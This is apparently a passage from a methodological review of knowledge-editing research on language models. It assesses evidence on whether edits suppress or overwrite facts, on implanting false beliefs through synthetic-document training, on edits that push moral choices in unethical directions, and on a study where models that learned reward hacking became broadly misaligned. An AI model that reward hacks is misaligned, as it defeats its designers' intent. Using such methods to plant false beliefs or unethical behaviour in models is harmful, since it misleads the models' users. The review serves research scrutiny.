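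The study has no random masks of the same size as the learned mask, but its appendix compares the learned mask with simpler ways of deleting weights. Deleting the 30% of weights that the edit changed most reversed over 90% of edits. Deleting whole rows or columns reversed edits only when nearly the entire layer was gone, so damaging an arbitrary 10% of the layer would probably not reverse them.

Another of these comparisons makes the results harder to interpret. When the researchers selected the largest weights in the edited matrix, setting them to zero reversed far more edits than resetting them to their values before the edit. Resetting a weight removes only the edit's contribution, while zeroing it also deletes its original value, so some of the reversal from zeroing must come from deleting original values. The learned mask also sets weights to zero, and ROME had changed only 18% of those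 weights by a large amount.

The paper also reports that the total change at the masked positions is a tenth of the total for the whole matrix (1.85 against 18.47 on GPT-2 XL). But the mask covers only a tenth of the matrix. If these totals are sums of absolute changes, a random tenth of the weights would give about the same total. If they are Euclidean norms, the masked weights changed about a third as much as a typical weight in the matrix.

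The shared mask shows that deleting certain weights counteracts many different edits. It does not show that all edits target the same few weights, because ROME's update changes nearly every entry of the matrix. That matrix has over 10 million positions in GPT-2 XL, so training may have found deletions that push the layer's output away from new answers in general.

The fall from 98% to 38% is also not decisive evidence that edits need the deleted weights. ROME calculates its update as if every weight in the matrix were active. If the mask then deletes a tenth of them, the key no longer retrieves the intended value, and ROME has no procedure for finding another way to produce it. A fairer test of necessity would use an editor that accounts for the deleted weights, and would compare the learned mask with random masks that delete the same number of weights from each output dimension. Even with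 the learned mask, 38% of the edits succeeded, so those edits did not need the deleted weights.

In a later study, *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran part of the missing control. They trained masks of this kind for five editing methods and applied them to unedited models. On GPT-2 XL, the share of facts recalled correctly fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%. On GPT-J it fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, and on Llama 3 it barely changed. The masks therefore do not improve recall in every model, edited or unedited, which supports Holmov and colleagues. But on GPT-2 XL they also delete weights that the model needs for ordinary recall.

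### Does excess attention explain the edits?

Holmov and colleagues propose that edits work through "overattention": the edited block writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's name, and attention in later layers gives that signal so much weight that it overrides the old answer. They argue that feed-forward blocks in later layers still process the original fact.

To test this, they used the logit lens, which treats a vector from inside the model as if it were the final hidden state and calculates which words it makes more likely. They measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs supported the old and new answers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, but not in Qwen. In GPT-2 XL, the edited block's support for the answer was 35 times its usual level, and attention's contributions rose soon afterwards. In LLaMA, the edited block's contribution rose only modestly, but attention's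 rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases in both models and left most feed-forward contributions roughly unchanged.

These measurements do not show that the model attends more to the subject. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier tokens, so its contribution can rise because the weights change or because the vectors do. Suppose the layer gives "Darrieux" a weight of 0.2 and the vector there supports "English" with a strength of 1, for a contribution of 0.2. If an edit raises the strength to 10 but leaves the weight at 0.2, the contribution rises to 2 with no increase in attention to the name. To support the claim of excess attention, the researchers would need to measure the weights.

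The mask's effect on attention also cannot show whether excess attention makes the edit succeed. The mask acts on the feed-forward matrix, before the attention layers in question, and removing a signal at its source reduces everything that depends on it. A more direct test would keep the edited matrix but force later layers to use the unedited model's attention weights. If the model still gave the new answer, excess attention could not be the reason the edit succeeded.

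The LLaMA figures may also be wrong. After ROME's edits, LLaMA assigned the new answer an average probability of only 0.02%, compared with 87% for GPT-2 XL. ROME normally makes the new answer very probable, so the scoring may have used the wrong token, such as a version of the word without its preceding space. If so, some of the LLaMA results in the table above would be unreliable too.

### Subtracting an edit from the weights

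Researchers can also undo edits without training a mask. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. ROME adds a single rank-one piece, which may be large enough to stand out. The researchers deleted the largest pieces of each edited matrix and checked whether the model gave the same next token as before the edit. They needed neither the original matrix nor any information about the edited fact.

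Across 310 ROME edits from 31 relations, the best settings restored the original prediction in 94% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. On GPT-2 XL, deleting only the largest piece restored it in 87% of cases. Deleting pieces removed the edited answer more often than it restored the original prediction. With 12 pieces deleted, for instance, Qwen2.5 gave the original answer in 63% of cases, the edited answer in 26%, and neither in 11%.

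This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on an edit to keep information hidden, but it is much weaker evidence that the old fact was active in the edited model. On GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had almost the same direction as ROME's update (cosine similarity 0.98), so deleting it came close to subtracting the edit. Similarly, if someone adds 7 to 5 to get 12, anyone who can identify the 7 can recover the 5, even though the 12 contains no separate, suppressed 5. Subtracting the edit would restore the old answer whether or not other layers still supported it.

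*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that different edits occupy different, sparse parts of these large pieces, so each can be reversed separately. This could be true even if a single mask can undo many edits at once, because the mask may exploit a weakness common to all the edits while the information about each new fact remains separate.

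### Prompts that bring the old answer back

The experiments described so far all change the edited weights. Recovering the old answer from a prompt alone would be better evidence that the edited model itself can still produce it.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes before the prompt. The paper tests three kinds of added text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact, such as "Is French the language of Danielle Darrieux?" On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, facts edited with AlphaEdit reverted in 73%, 68% and 35% of cases, respectively. The researchers kept only cases that had already reverted after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, so these figures do not estimate how often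 edits revert in general.

They then looked for the internal states responsible. They ran the edited model on the ordinary prompt, but replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run with the misleading opening. Replacing the state at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable, mainly in early layers. Replacing the state at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, mainly in later layers. This reversal is unavoidable in the very last layers, because the final state determines the output, so the informative result is how early it begins.

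The researchers used the logit lens to find attention heads in later layers whose outputs favoured the old answer. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, switching these heads off lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore help to cause the reversal, but the old answer was still more probable on average without them.

The paper also traces the old answer to particular directions in the heads' output matrices, using the same kind of decomposition as Youssef and colleagues. The old answer was among the top words for these directions far more often than the new one. But the researchers had selected the directions by how much they raised the old answer's probability, which partly explains this difference. Removing the most important 10% of directions is a better test, and it reduced the old answer's probability from 61%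 to 49%.

None of this shows where the heads got the old answer. All three openings contain or describe it, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt. The paper reports what the heads write, but not which tokens they attend to. At the subject's last token, where the model is supposed to recall facts about a person, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, even after the misleading opening. That result fits copying quite well. An opening that repeats a third answer, such as "German", would be an obvious control. If the model then output "German" about as often as it had returned to "French", the reversal would be weak evidence that the model had retained "French".

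Baser and colleagues avoid most of this problem. They used 1,000 edited facts to train a prefix of 16 vectors that goes before any prompt, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. The prefix cannot contain the old answers to the test facts individually, and the edited weights do not change. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80% of the test facts. A version made of ordinary text tokens restored 49%.

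In the researchers' own control, the same prefixes raised the share of correct answers in unedited models, from 33% to 52–62% on GPT-J and from 53% to 63–77% on Llama 3. The prefixes therefore do more than undo edits, and may train the model to answer immediately or to favour the answers that are common for each relation. The measure also counts any match with the unedited model's next word as a recovery, even if that word was not the correct answer. The unedited GPT-2 XL began its reply with the correct answer for only 15% of facts. If the researchers used the same facts to measure recovery, most of the successes on that model involve some other word.

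Their internal measurements are more informative. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix changed the subject's key so that it overlapped less with the edited key, which reduced the size of the edit's contribution at the subject's last token by 64% to 87%. The model then behaved much as it would have without the edit. This suggests that the old association often survives for keys that the edit barely affects, but it does not show that the old association was competing with the new one on the ordinary prompt. The edit's contribution shrank by a similar amount for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so reducing that contribution is not enough on its own to recover a fact.

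### What changes when an edit succeeds

Cao and colleagues studied ordinary prompts. They compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after editing, using ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt. For each attention and feed-forward output c, they calculated its contribution to an answer y:

contribution = log p(y, with c added) − log p(y, without c)

Each probability comes from applying the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the prompt. After successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the increase in the new answer's probability. Attention and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers both reduced the old answer's probability. Feed-forward blocks did little to raise the new answer's probability in GPT-2 XL but raised it somewhat in LLaMA2.

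The comparison of successful and failed edits used about 50 of each for every method. The source of some failures is unclear. ROME succeeded on all 120 CounterFact edits in both models, so its failed edits must have come from other facts or from a different definition of success.

Attention's prominence is also not very surprising, because ROME and MEMIT take effect at the subject's name. Unless the prompt ends there, some attention layer has to carry the new answer to the end of the prompt. The measurements are useful for showing which layers do this, but attention would probably have been prominent whether the edit had suppressed the old fact or overwritten it.

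The drop in the old answer's probability does not settle the question either, because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose "French" has a score of 2 and "English" a score of 0, ignoring all other words. "French" has a probability of 88%. If a component adds 4 to the score for "English" and leaves the score for "French" unchanged, the probability of "French" falls to 12%. By Cao and colleagues' measure, that component suppresses the old answer, even though it only promotes the new one.

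This may explain an apparent conflict with Holmov and colleagues, who found that feed-forward blocks after the edited layer behaved similarly for old and new facts. They measured contributions to each word's score before the scores become probabilities, so a higher score for "English" would not automatically lower their figure for "French". Running both measures on the same edits would show whether the two studies really disagree.

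Cao and colleagues also tested whether they could change answers by steering, which means altering the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. On GPT-2 XL, steering the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of cases, while steering the feed-forward outputs in the same layers did so in only 3%. This is causal evidence that attention outputs can control the answer. It does not show how a different intervention works, just as a successful edit at a layer does not show that the layer stored the fact.

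All three studies connect attention in later layers with the final answer. In Holmov and colleagues' and Cao and colleagues' experiments, this attention carries the new answer, while in the work on superficial editing, some heads carry the old answer after a misleading opening to the prompt. These findings are compatible if attention mainly passes on whatever earlier processing or the prompt supplies. However, they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because all three studies rely on the logit lens or a close relative, which can give misleading results for middle layers if these represent words differently from the last layer.

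### An experiment to separate suppression from overwriting

A simple test for ROME needs no mask or special prompt. It uses facts that the unedited model answers correctly in several wordings. At the last token of the person's name, the test replaces the edited block's output with the block's average output for many other people, so the edit has no direct effect at that token. If the model then gives the original answer, the other layers can supply the fact without this block. If it doesn't, they probably can't, and the edit may have overwritten something the model needed.

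Because ROME changes only one matrix, researchers can run this test on the unedited model and expect nearly the same result. They should also try replacements other than the average, since an unusual input could disrupt later layers and make a fact the model still stores appear lost.

Even if the other layers can supply "French", they may not be doing so while the edit is active. In the earlier numerical example, three layers contributed 5 towards "French" and the edit outweighed them with −8. But an edit could also change the hidden state so much that those layers no longer contribute, leaving the old fact dormant and nothing competing with the new answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers could remove the later blocks' outputs from the edited model and see whether the score for "French" falls relative to "German". Comparing two answers that the edit was not meant to promote avoids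 the problem of "English" taking probability from both.

MEMIT and fine-tuning can change several layers, so studies of them need a stronger control. Researchers could train two small models on the same invented facts, except that one model learns that a person speaks French and the other learns that the person speaks English. They would edit the first model to output "English", then apply the same recovery method to both. If "French" appeared only in the edited model, it would have to come from something that model had learned and the edit had not removed. If "French" appeared equally often in both, the recovery method would be supplying the answer. The recovery method should be trained on facts whose relations and answers differ from those in the test. The same control would help with probes of implanted beliefs.

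| Behaviour after the edit | Evidence from inside the model | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the new answer | None | The output changed; the old fact may or may not survive |
| The old answer returns after a prompt that mentions it | Later attention heads carry the old answer | The edit is fragile; the model may be recalling the answer or copying it |
| The old answer returns after someone removes the edit from the weights | The deleted part closely matches the update | The edit is reversible; the old fact may have had no influence while the edit was in place |
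| The model gives the new answer | Other layers still favour the old answer over unrelated ones | Suppression, for the facts and model tested |
| The old answer does not return under any method tried | Other layers cannot supply it, although they could before the edit | Overwriting, as far as these methods can detect |

The last row cannot apply to ROME, because ROME leaves the other layers' weights unchanged. Gu and colleagues call their multiple-choice results surface compliance. These results belong in the first row because they come only from the model's answers.

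## Edits meant to change beliefs and judgement

Some researchers use edits to try to change what a model assumes when it reasons, how it judges a business plan, or what it does when it faces a moral choice. Results from single-fact edits, which replace an answer such as "French", are a weak guide to whether these broader edits work.

ROME stores one new value under the key for one name. An instruction such as "judge market size strictly" has no name to use as a key, because it should affect the model's response to every business plan. The researcher has to invent a subject and an object for it, and the edit may fail because of that translation. The result is also harder to score, since a strict judge could reasonably give a plan either a 2 or a 3. CounterFact contains thousands of separate facts, but a study of expert judgement has only as many independent targets as experts, however many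 scores each expert gives (the design effect again).

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted detailed false accounts of the world in language models. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tried to make a model score business proposals as particular experts did. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared which parts of a model work best for different kinds of learning. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) edited moral choices. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tried to change a model's attitude to cheating on its training tasks.

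| | Independent targets | Held-out tests | Comparisons | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 24 false facts | Practical tasks, indirect questions, challenges | Unedited model, prompting, AlphaEdit | Training on synthetic documents often implants beliefs that behave like real knowledge |
| Lin and colleagues | 9 experts | 438 proposals | Unedited model, prompting, fine-tuning | Expert judgement is often not localised or stable enough to edit |
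| Ramnauth and Scassellati | 25 items for each of 5 kinds of learning | 22 questions per item | Training all layers, equal numbers of trained weights | The best place to train depends on what the model is learning |
| Huang and colleagues | 5 repeated edits per condition | 1,001 moral scenarios in 10 sets | Unedited model, prompting | One edit can shift a model's moral behaviour in general |
| Jose and Stastny | 1 attitude | Behaviour after further training | A prompt used during that training | A model can express the intended belief without the intended effect on later learning |

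### Measuring belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other texts as if a false claim were true, and the researchers train the target model on them. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with one claim implanted at a time.

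The first part of belief depth is whether the model applies the claim in related contexts. For the baking claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Synthetic documents and prompting both did well on such tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly and often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest.

Slocum and colleagues used a model to judge whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth, and they left unclear replies out of the score. If 30 replies out of 100 fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 60 are unclear, the score is 75%. A method that leaves a model confused could therefore look better than it is.

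The second part is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, but the model often gave up prompted beliefs. However, the instruction to answer from common sense contradicts a prompt that states the false claim, so a prompted model that gives up the claim may be following the other instruction.

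*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt lists. These models gave up those facts more easily when challenged than did 25 models that had each learned one fact from synthetic documents.

The third part is internal representation, measured with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classed the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. Since prompted beliefs passed this test even though the model gave them up when challenged, passing it is not enough to show a deep belief.

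A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones and left another 20 alone, then trained probes on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts. After document training, they missed all those about events too recent for the model's original training data, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. The model may still believe a fact that the probe detects, because the probe relied partly on a feature related to how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising. Implanting true facts in the same way controls for some of these differences, but not all.

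### Where implanted beliefs stayed fragile

The least plausible claims were the hardest to implant. Across the 24 facts, the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success on most measures. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

Estimates for each type of fact are less certain because they are based on few facts, with nine blatantly false claims and five facts in each of the other three categories. If the standard deviation of success rates between facts were 20 percentage points, an average over five facts would have a 95% interval of about 25 points either way.

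The model could also have been playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It answered direct questions as intended but, unlike the models trained on documents, did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. This is good evidence against simple pretence. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that beliefs implanted this way remain open to the same doubts about role-play and context as a model's ordinary beliefs. In the gravity example, for instance, the law the model endorsed depended on the task.

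The word "belief" can also mislead because the tests measure how a claim functions after training, not whether the model had good reason to accept it. Training implanted the more plausible claims even when each document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A person who read and trusted that warning would not have believed the claims.

### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

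AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new one, while the false accounts ran to several paragraphs. Slocum and colleagues therefore turned each clause into a one-sentence claim and had a language model rewrite it as an edit. Changing "350°F" to "450°F" fits this format well, but the claim that a Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48% does not. If the edit leaves out the year and place, the model can't connect the claim with the others, but if the edit includes them, the key also represents the extra words.

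Splitting up a long account also creates a problem, because many of its sentences have the same subject. The S2RKE tests showed that AlphaEdit can struggle when several edits share a subject and therefore a key. In the belief study, writing more versions of each claim did not consistently help, as one would expect if shared keys were part of the problem.

The study may also not have used standard AlphaEdit. According to its appendix, the edits changed the up-projection matrix, the first matrix in a feed-forward block, but AlphaEdit normally changes the second. This may only be a mistake in the description, but if the code did the same, the results would not test the standard method.

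The comparison is fair for someone choosing a method to implant a whole story. It is much less informative about whether a model can deeply believe a successful single-fact edit. To test this, researchers could use only claims that fit one triple, check that each edit worked on its own prompt, and then run the belief tests on the edits that worked.

Studies comparing knowledge editing with document training should also give both methods the same single claim. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, answers to direct questions hardly changed, but performance on indirect questions improved greatly. Some of the advantage of synthetic documents therefore comes from their variety, which a list of short triples lacks.

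### Imitating nine experts

Lin and colleagues tested whether AlphaEdit could make Llama-3.1-8B score business proposals as a particular expert had. Three experts from language-processing research and six from the IT industry had rated proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity and market size. The table shows the model's accuracy, the percentage of its scores that exactly matched the expert's. These edits used the expert's professional background but not the expert's stated criteria.

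| Expert | Unedited model | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 31.9 |
| C | 2.3 | 10.9 | 29.1 | 23.3 |
| D | 9.4 | 30.4 | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 22.8 |
| F | 15.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 19.1 | 31.0 | 31.7 |
| H | 14.4 | 30.3 | 32.8 | 34.4 |
| I | 14.3 | 22.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 |

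Editing raised accuracy for eight experts and left it unchanged for the ninth. Fine-tuning did better than editing for four experts and worse for five. On average, fine-tuning led by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval across experts from −3.5 to 11.1. Without expert D, it would lead by about 1 point. These results don't show that either method is better.

The researchers also do not seem to have tested every method on the same items. For expert C, the unedited and AlphaEdit scores correspond to 1 and 10 correct answers out of 43, but the other two scores correspond to 6 and 16 out of 55. The other experts' figures have similar inconsistencies, so some of the differences in score could come from easier or harder test items.

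The AlphaEdit column may be too favourable as well. Its average is 29.4%, but in a separate analysis average accuracy peaked at 25.4%, after six edits. The table could therefore show each expert's accuracy at the number of edits that worked best for that expert. If the researchers chose those numbers using the test scores, some of the gain is due to chance.

In Lin and colleagues' study, editing tended to help more when the expert was further from the unedited model. It gained nothing for expert A, the closest, and 21 points for expert C, the furthest away. Across the nine experts, the correlation between the starting score and the gain is −0.73, though part of this is unavoidable because a low starting score leaves more room to improve. These results do not fit well with the researchers' suggestion that editing works when an expert is already close to the unedited model and works poorly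 when the gap is large.

The edits also may not have captured anything about individual experts. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the edit lowered accuracy for seven experts and raised it for one. The unedited model matched the experts' innovativeness scores 1.2% of the time, so it probably gave scores that they rarely used. An edit that moved all scores up or down could then improve accuracy without conveying any expert's standards. A simple control would edit the model with expert B's background and test it against expert A's scores. If accuracy rose as much as it did with A's own background, that would mean the edit had adjusted the scale.

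Accuracy improved by 26 points for technical validity and 21 for market size, but only 1 for competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the proposal contains the necessary evidence. However, they first list market size among the dimensions that often need outside knowledge, and later among those that can be judged from the proposal alone. Their explanation would be more convincing if they had classified the dimensions before seeing the results.

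The experts were not consistent either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of scores stayed the same, although none moved by more than one point. The reported percentages would fit a sample of eight scores, so this check may have been very small. Still, it makes 100% exact agreement an unreasonable target. Agreement within one point is a better standard, but the edited model fell short of that too, at 58.5%.

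Lin and colleagues' data support the finding that editing brought the model's scores closer to those of most of these nine experts, but left them far from a match. The data cannot show that expert judgement is not localised enough to edit. The study used one model, one editor and a small number of experts, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and it did not compare edits at different layers. Even that comparison would have been weak evidence, because the GPT-J experiments on causal tracing found that how well an edit works at a layer is a poor indicator of whether the model stores the information there.

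### Does the best location depend on what the model learns?

Ramnauth and Scassellati compared layers by training LoRA adapters, which add a small set of trainable weights, in the early, middle, late or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They taught the model new word meanings, facts, rules for when to take an action, causal rules or multi-step procedures. They then measured acquisition (success on the trained item and its paraphrases), transfer (success on less direct questions) and boundedness (not applying what was learned where it should not apply).

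The table compares one well-performing region for each kind of learning with training in all layers. Figures are percentages.

| What the model learned | Region | Acquisition, region | Acquisition, all layers | Transfer, region | Transfer, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Early | 97.2 | 99.7 | 40.6 | 84.9 |
| Facts | Late | 52.1 | 89.6 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| Rules for actions | Middle | 88.0 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.2 |
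| Causal rules | Middle | 98.5 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 |
| Procedures | Middle | 75.6 | 82.7 | 62.4 | 68.7 |

The part of a model that works well for editing facts does not work well for every other kind of edit. Surprisingly, facts were harder to confine to one region than rules for actions, which is evidence against assuming that facts are local and behaviour is spread out. The rules were simple and artificial, though, so they are a poor substitute for an expert's judgement.

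A single score is also not enough to evaluate edits that teach rules for actions. Training in late layers reached 93.1% acquisition, slightly higher than training in middle layers. But its boundedness was 21.6 points lower, meaning the model more often acted when it should have held back. Measuring acquisition alone would rank the late layers higher and miss this problem.

Even for facts, the best layer to edit depends on the method. LoRA did better in late layers than in early ones, whereas MEMIT, a locate-then-edit method, worked best in fairly early layers of LLaMA2-7B. Unlike MEMIT, LoRA can change how every token is processed, including the last, so it can adjust the answer directly near the end of the network.

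The study's confidence intervals are too narrow for claims about new facts or rules. Each comes from three training runs with different random seeds, and a 95% bootstrap interval from three results is just the range from the lowest to the highest. That range contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time, and it leaves out the variation between the 25 items of each kind.

The checks on other models are better evidence that the pattern is not specific to Llama. In all five models tested, late layers worked better than early ones for transferring facts, and middle layers worked better than late ones for withholding an action. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in the full pattern of results (34%) than the kind of learning did (25%), so Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim that the best locations are the same in every model. They also set the amount of training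 for Llama and reused it for the other models, which may account for some of the differences.

### Edits to moral choices

Huang and colleagues extended editing to behavior by treating a situation as the subject and an action as the object. In one example, the situation is a student discussing a group project, and the action is either sharing the credit or exaggerating their own part. Other edits changed whether the model called an action right or wrong. ROME and a form of fine-tuning were highly effective on the edited scenarios, in both the ethical and the unethical direction.

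The larger claim is that a single edit can shift a model's "global moral alignment". Huang and colleagues tested this by making one edit and measuring accuracy on other scenarios, and they repeated the test five times. As in studies of factual edits, the number of edits limits the evidence more than the number of test questions does.

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the model now gives the same answer every time, which would be a much simpler effect than a change in values. Suppose a model classifies 80% of actions correctly, and an edit makes it label every action acceptable. If half the actions in the test are acceptable, as in these balanced datasets, accuracy falls to 50%. This effect would resemble the "loud facts" found after ordinary edits, where the new object turned up in answers about other subjects. Accuracy well below 50% would be harder to explain this way, as would a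 rise after an edit in the ethical direction.

Scoring acceptable and unacceptable actions separately would reveal such a bias. A neutral control would too, such as an edit to someone's mother tongue, which should not change moral answers. The paper compares edited models with unedited ones but does not describe such a control.

Its evidence that the edits cause little other damage is weak too. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the unedited Llama-3-8B scored 62.2%, which is about what it would get by always answering yes. On school maths problems it scored 99.6% without showing any working, which is implausibly high for this model. Scores on both tests barely changed after editing, but neither test seems likely to detect much damage.

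### Saying the right thing and learning the wrong lesson

A model's stated attitude can change without affecting how the model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny studied this with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a training task instead of doing what its designers intended. Models that learn to reward hack can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Earlier work had found that describing reward hacking as acceptable in training prompts prevents this spread.

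Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Models trained on the documents described reward hacking favourably and were more approving of their own reward-hacking outputs, but they still became broadly misaligned once further training had taught them to reward hack. In the same setting, the prompt prevented this misalignment.

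The researchers found that synthetic documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced new associations, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override existing ones. This fits the finding that implausible facts are harder to implant, although the link between reward hacking and other misbehaviour is not a fact that a model can simply state. If the researchers had only asked the model directly about its attitude, they would have counted the intervention as a success. The result shows that a model's later behaviour can conflict with its stated beliefs, but not how often this happens, because it concerns one attitude at the scales they tested.

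## How to word a claim so that it matches the evidence

Two papers could describe the same experiment differently, one saying that an edit changed the model's answer and the other that it rewrote the model's knowledge. A test of the model's output directly supports the first description. To judge the second description, readers need to know what "rewrote" and "knowledge" mean and what result would have shown it to be wrong. Authors can overstate a finding this way even if the experiment has no mistakes.

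### Three levels of causal claim

Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three levels. The lowest level, association, covers patterns in what researchers observe. The second, intervention, covers what happens when someone changes something. The highest, counterfactual, covers how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the internal workings of language models. Evidence at one level does not, on its own, support a claim at a higher level.

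| Level | Example from an editing study |
|---|---|
| Association | Edits to well-connected subjects did more damage than edits to other subjects |
| Intervention | Editing these weights raised the share of "English" answers from 2% to 90% |
| Counterfactual | The model answered "French" on this occasion, but would have answered "English" if its weights had been edited |

A study can intervene on every subject and still find only an association. In the first example, Takahashi and colleagues made all the edits themselves, but they did not separate a subject's connections from how often it appeared in training.

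Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest case, where a model always chooses its top prediction. Researchers can then run the edited and unedited versions on the same prompt and see whether the answer differs. This is harder when the model chooses words at random according to their probabilities, because two runs can differ even without an edit.

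*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to hold this randomness fixed. Sampling a word is equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each word's score and choosing the word with the highest total. The researchers took a sentence from the original model and drew random numbers that would have produced exactly that sentence. They then used the same numbers with the edited model, so any difference between the two sentences came from the edit.

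In one study, researchers used MEMIT to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT-2 XL, then took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. When the edited model generated these sentences again with the same random numbers, it wrote "Rome" in 54.6% of cases and still wrote "Paris" in 45.4%. The 54.6% is not an efficacy score, because the sentences were chosen for mentioning Paris and their random numbers may have favoured it. All 75 sentences also test a single edit, so they are weak evidence about other MEMIT edits.

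The method can also measure side effects. For two MEMIT edits, the researchers compared how the original and edited models continued randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the edited facts. The edited model's text typically differed from the original's by 10% to 15% in normalised edit distance, which measures how much of one text would have to change to produce the other. If the two models sampled with different random numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because two samples from the same model also differ.

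Editing a model cannot settle some counterfactual questions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of whether the same input would have produced a different output if the model's weights "had encoded different knowledge". An edit is only one of many ways to change the weights, so it cannot show what the model would have answered if its training text had described Danielle Darrieux as a native English speaker. To find that out, researchers would have to train a second model on altered text.

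### Estimands and identification assumptions

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a research question, such as the rise in the share of CounterFact records on which GPT-2 XL prefers the new object. "How well the edit works" is too vague to be an estimand. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to determine the estimand.

Suppose an unedited model answers "French" in 90% of runs and "English" in 10%, and after an edit it gives each answer in 50% of runs. We want to estimate the share of the original "French" runs that would have been "English" with the edited weights. That share is at least 40/90, or 44%, because "French" answers fell by 40 percentage points. It is at most 50/90, or 56%, because only half of the edited model's answers are "English".

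The Gumbel method gives 44%, while drawing new random numbers for the edited model gives 50%. More runs would not narrow this range, because both methods reproduce the observed percentages exactly. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the model turns random numbers into words. Ravfogel and colleagues state their assumption and defend it mainly by its simplicity and long use in decision-making research.

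Claims about mechanisms depend on assumptions too. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers often report a validation score where they should state an assumption. The score measures what changed when the researchers intervened, but attributing that change to one mechanism rather than another requires an identification assumption. Activation patching, for example, requires the assumption that the patch does not work through a normally dormant pathway. A large effect does not support that assumption, because a dormant pathway could also produce one.

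Editing researchers can mistake high efficacy for evidence of where a model stored a fact. An efficacy score of 100% shows that an edit at some layer controls the answer. To conclude that the layer held the old fact, researchers must also assume that the edit would have failed at a layer that did not hold it. In the GPT-J experiments, ROME worked almost equally well in most layers, which is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

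### Two audits of published claims

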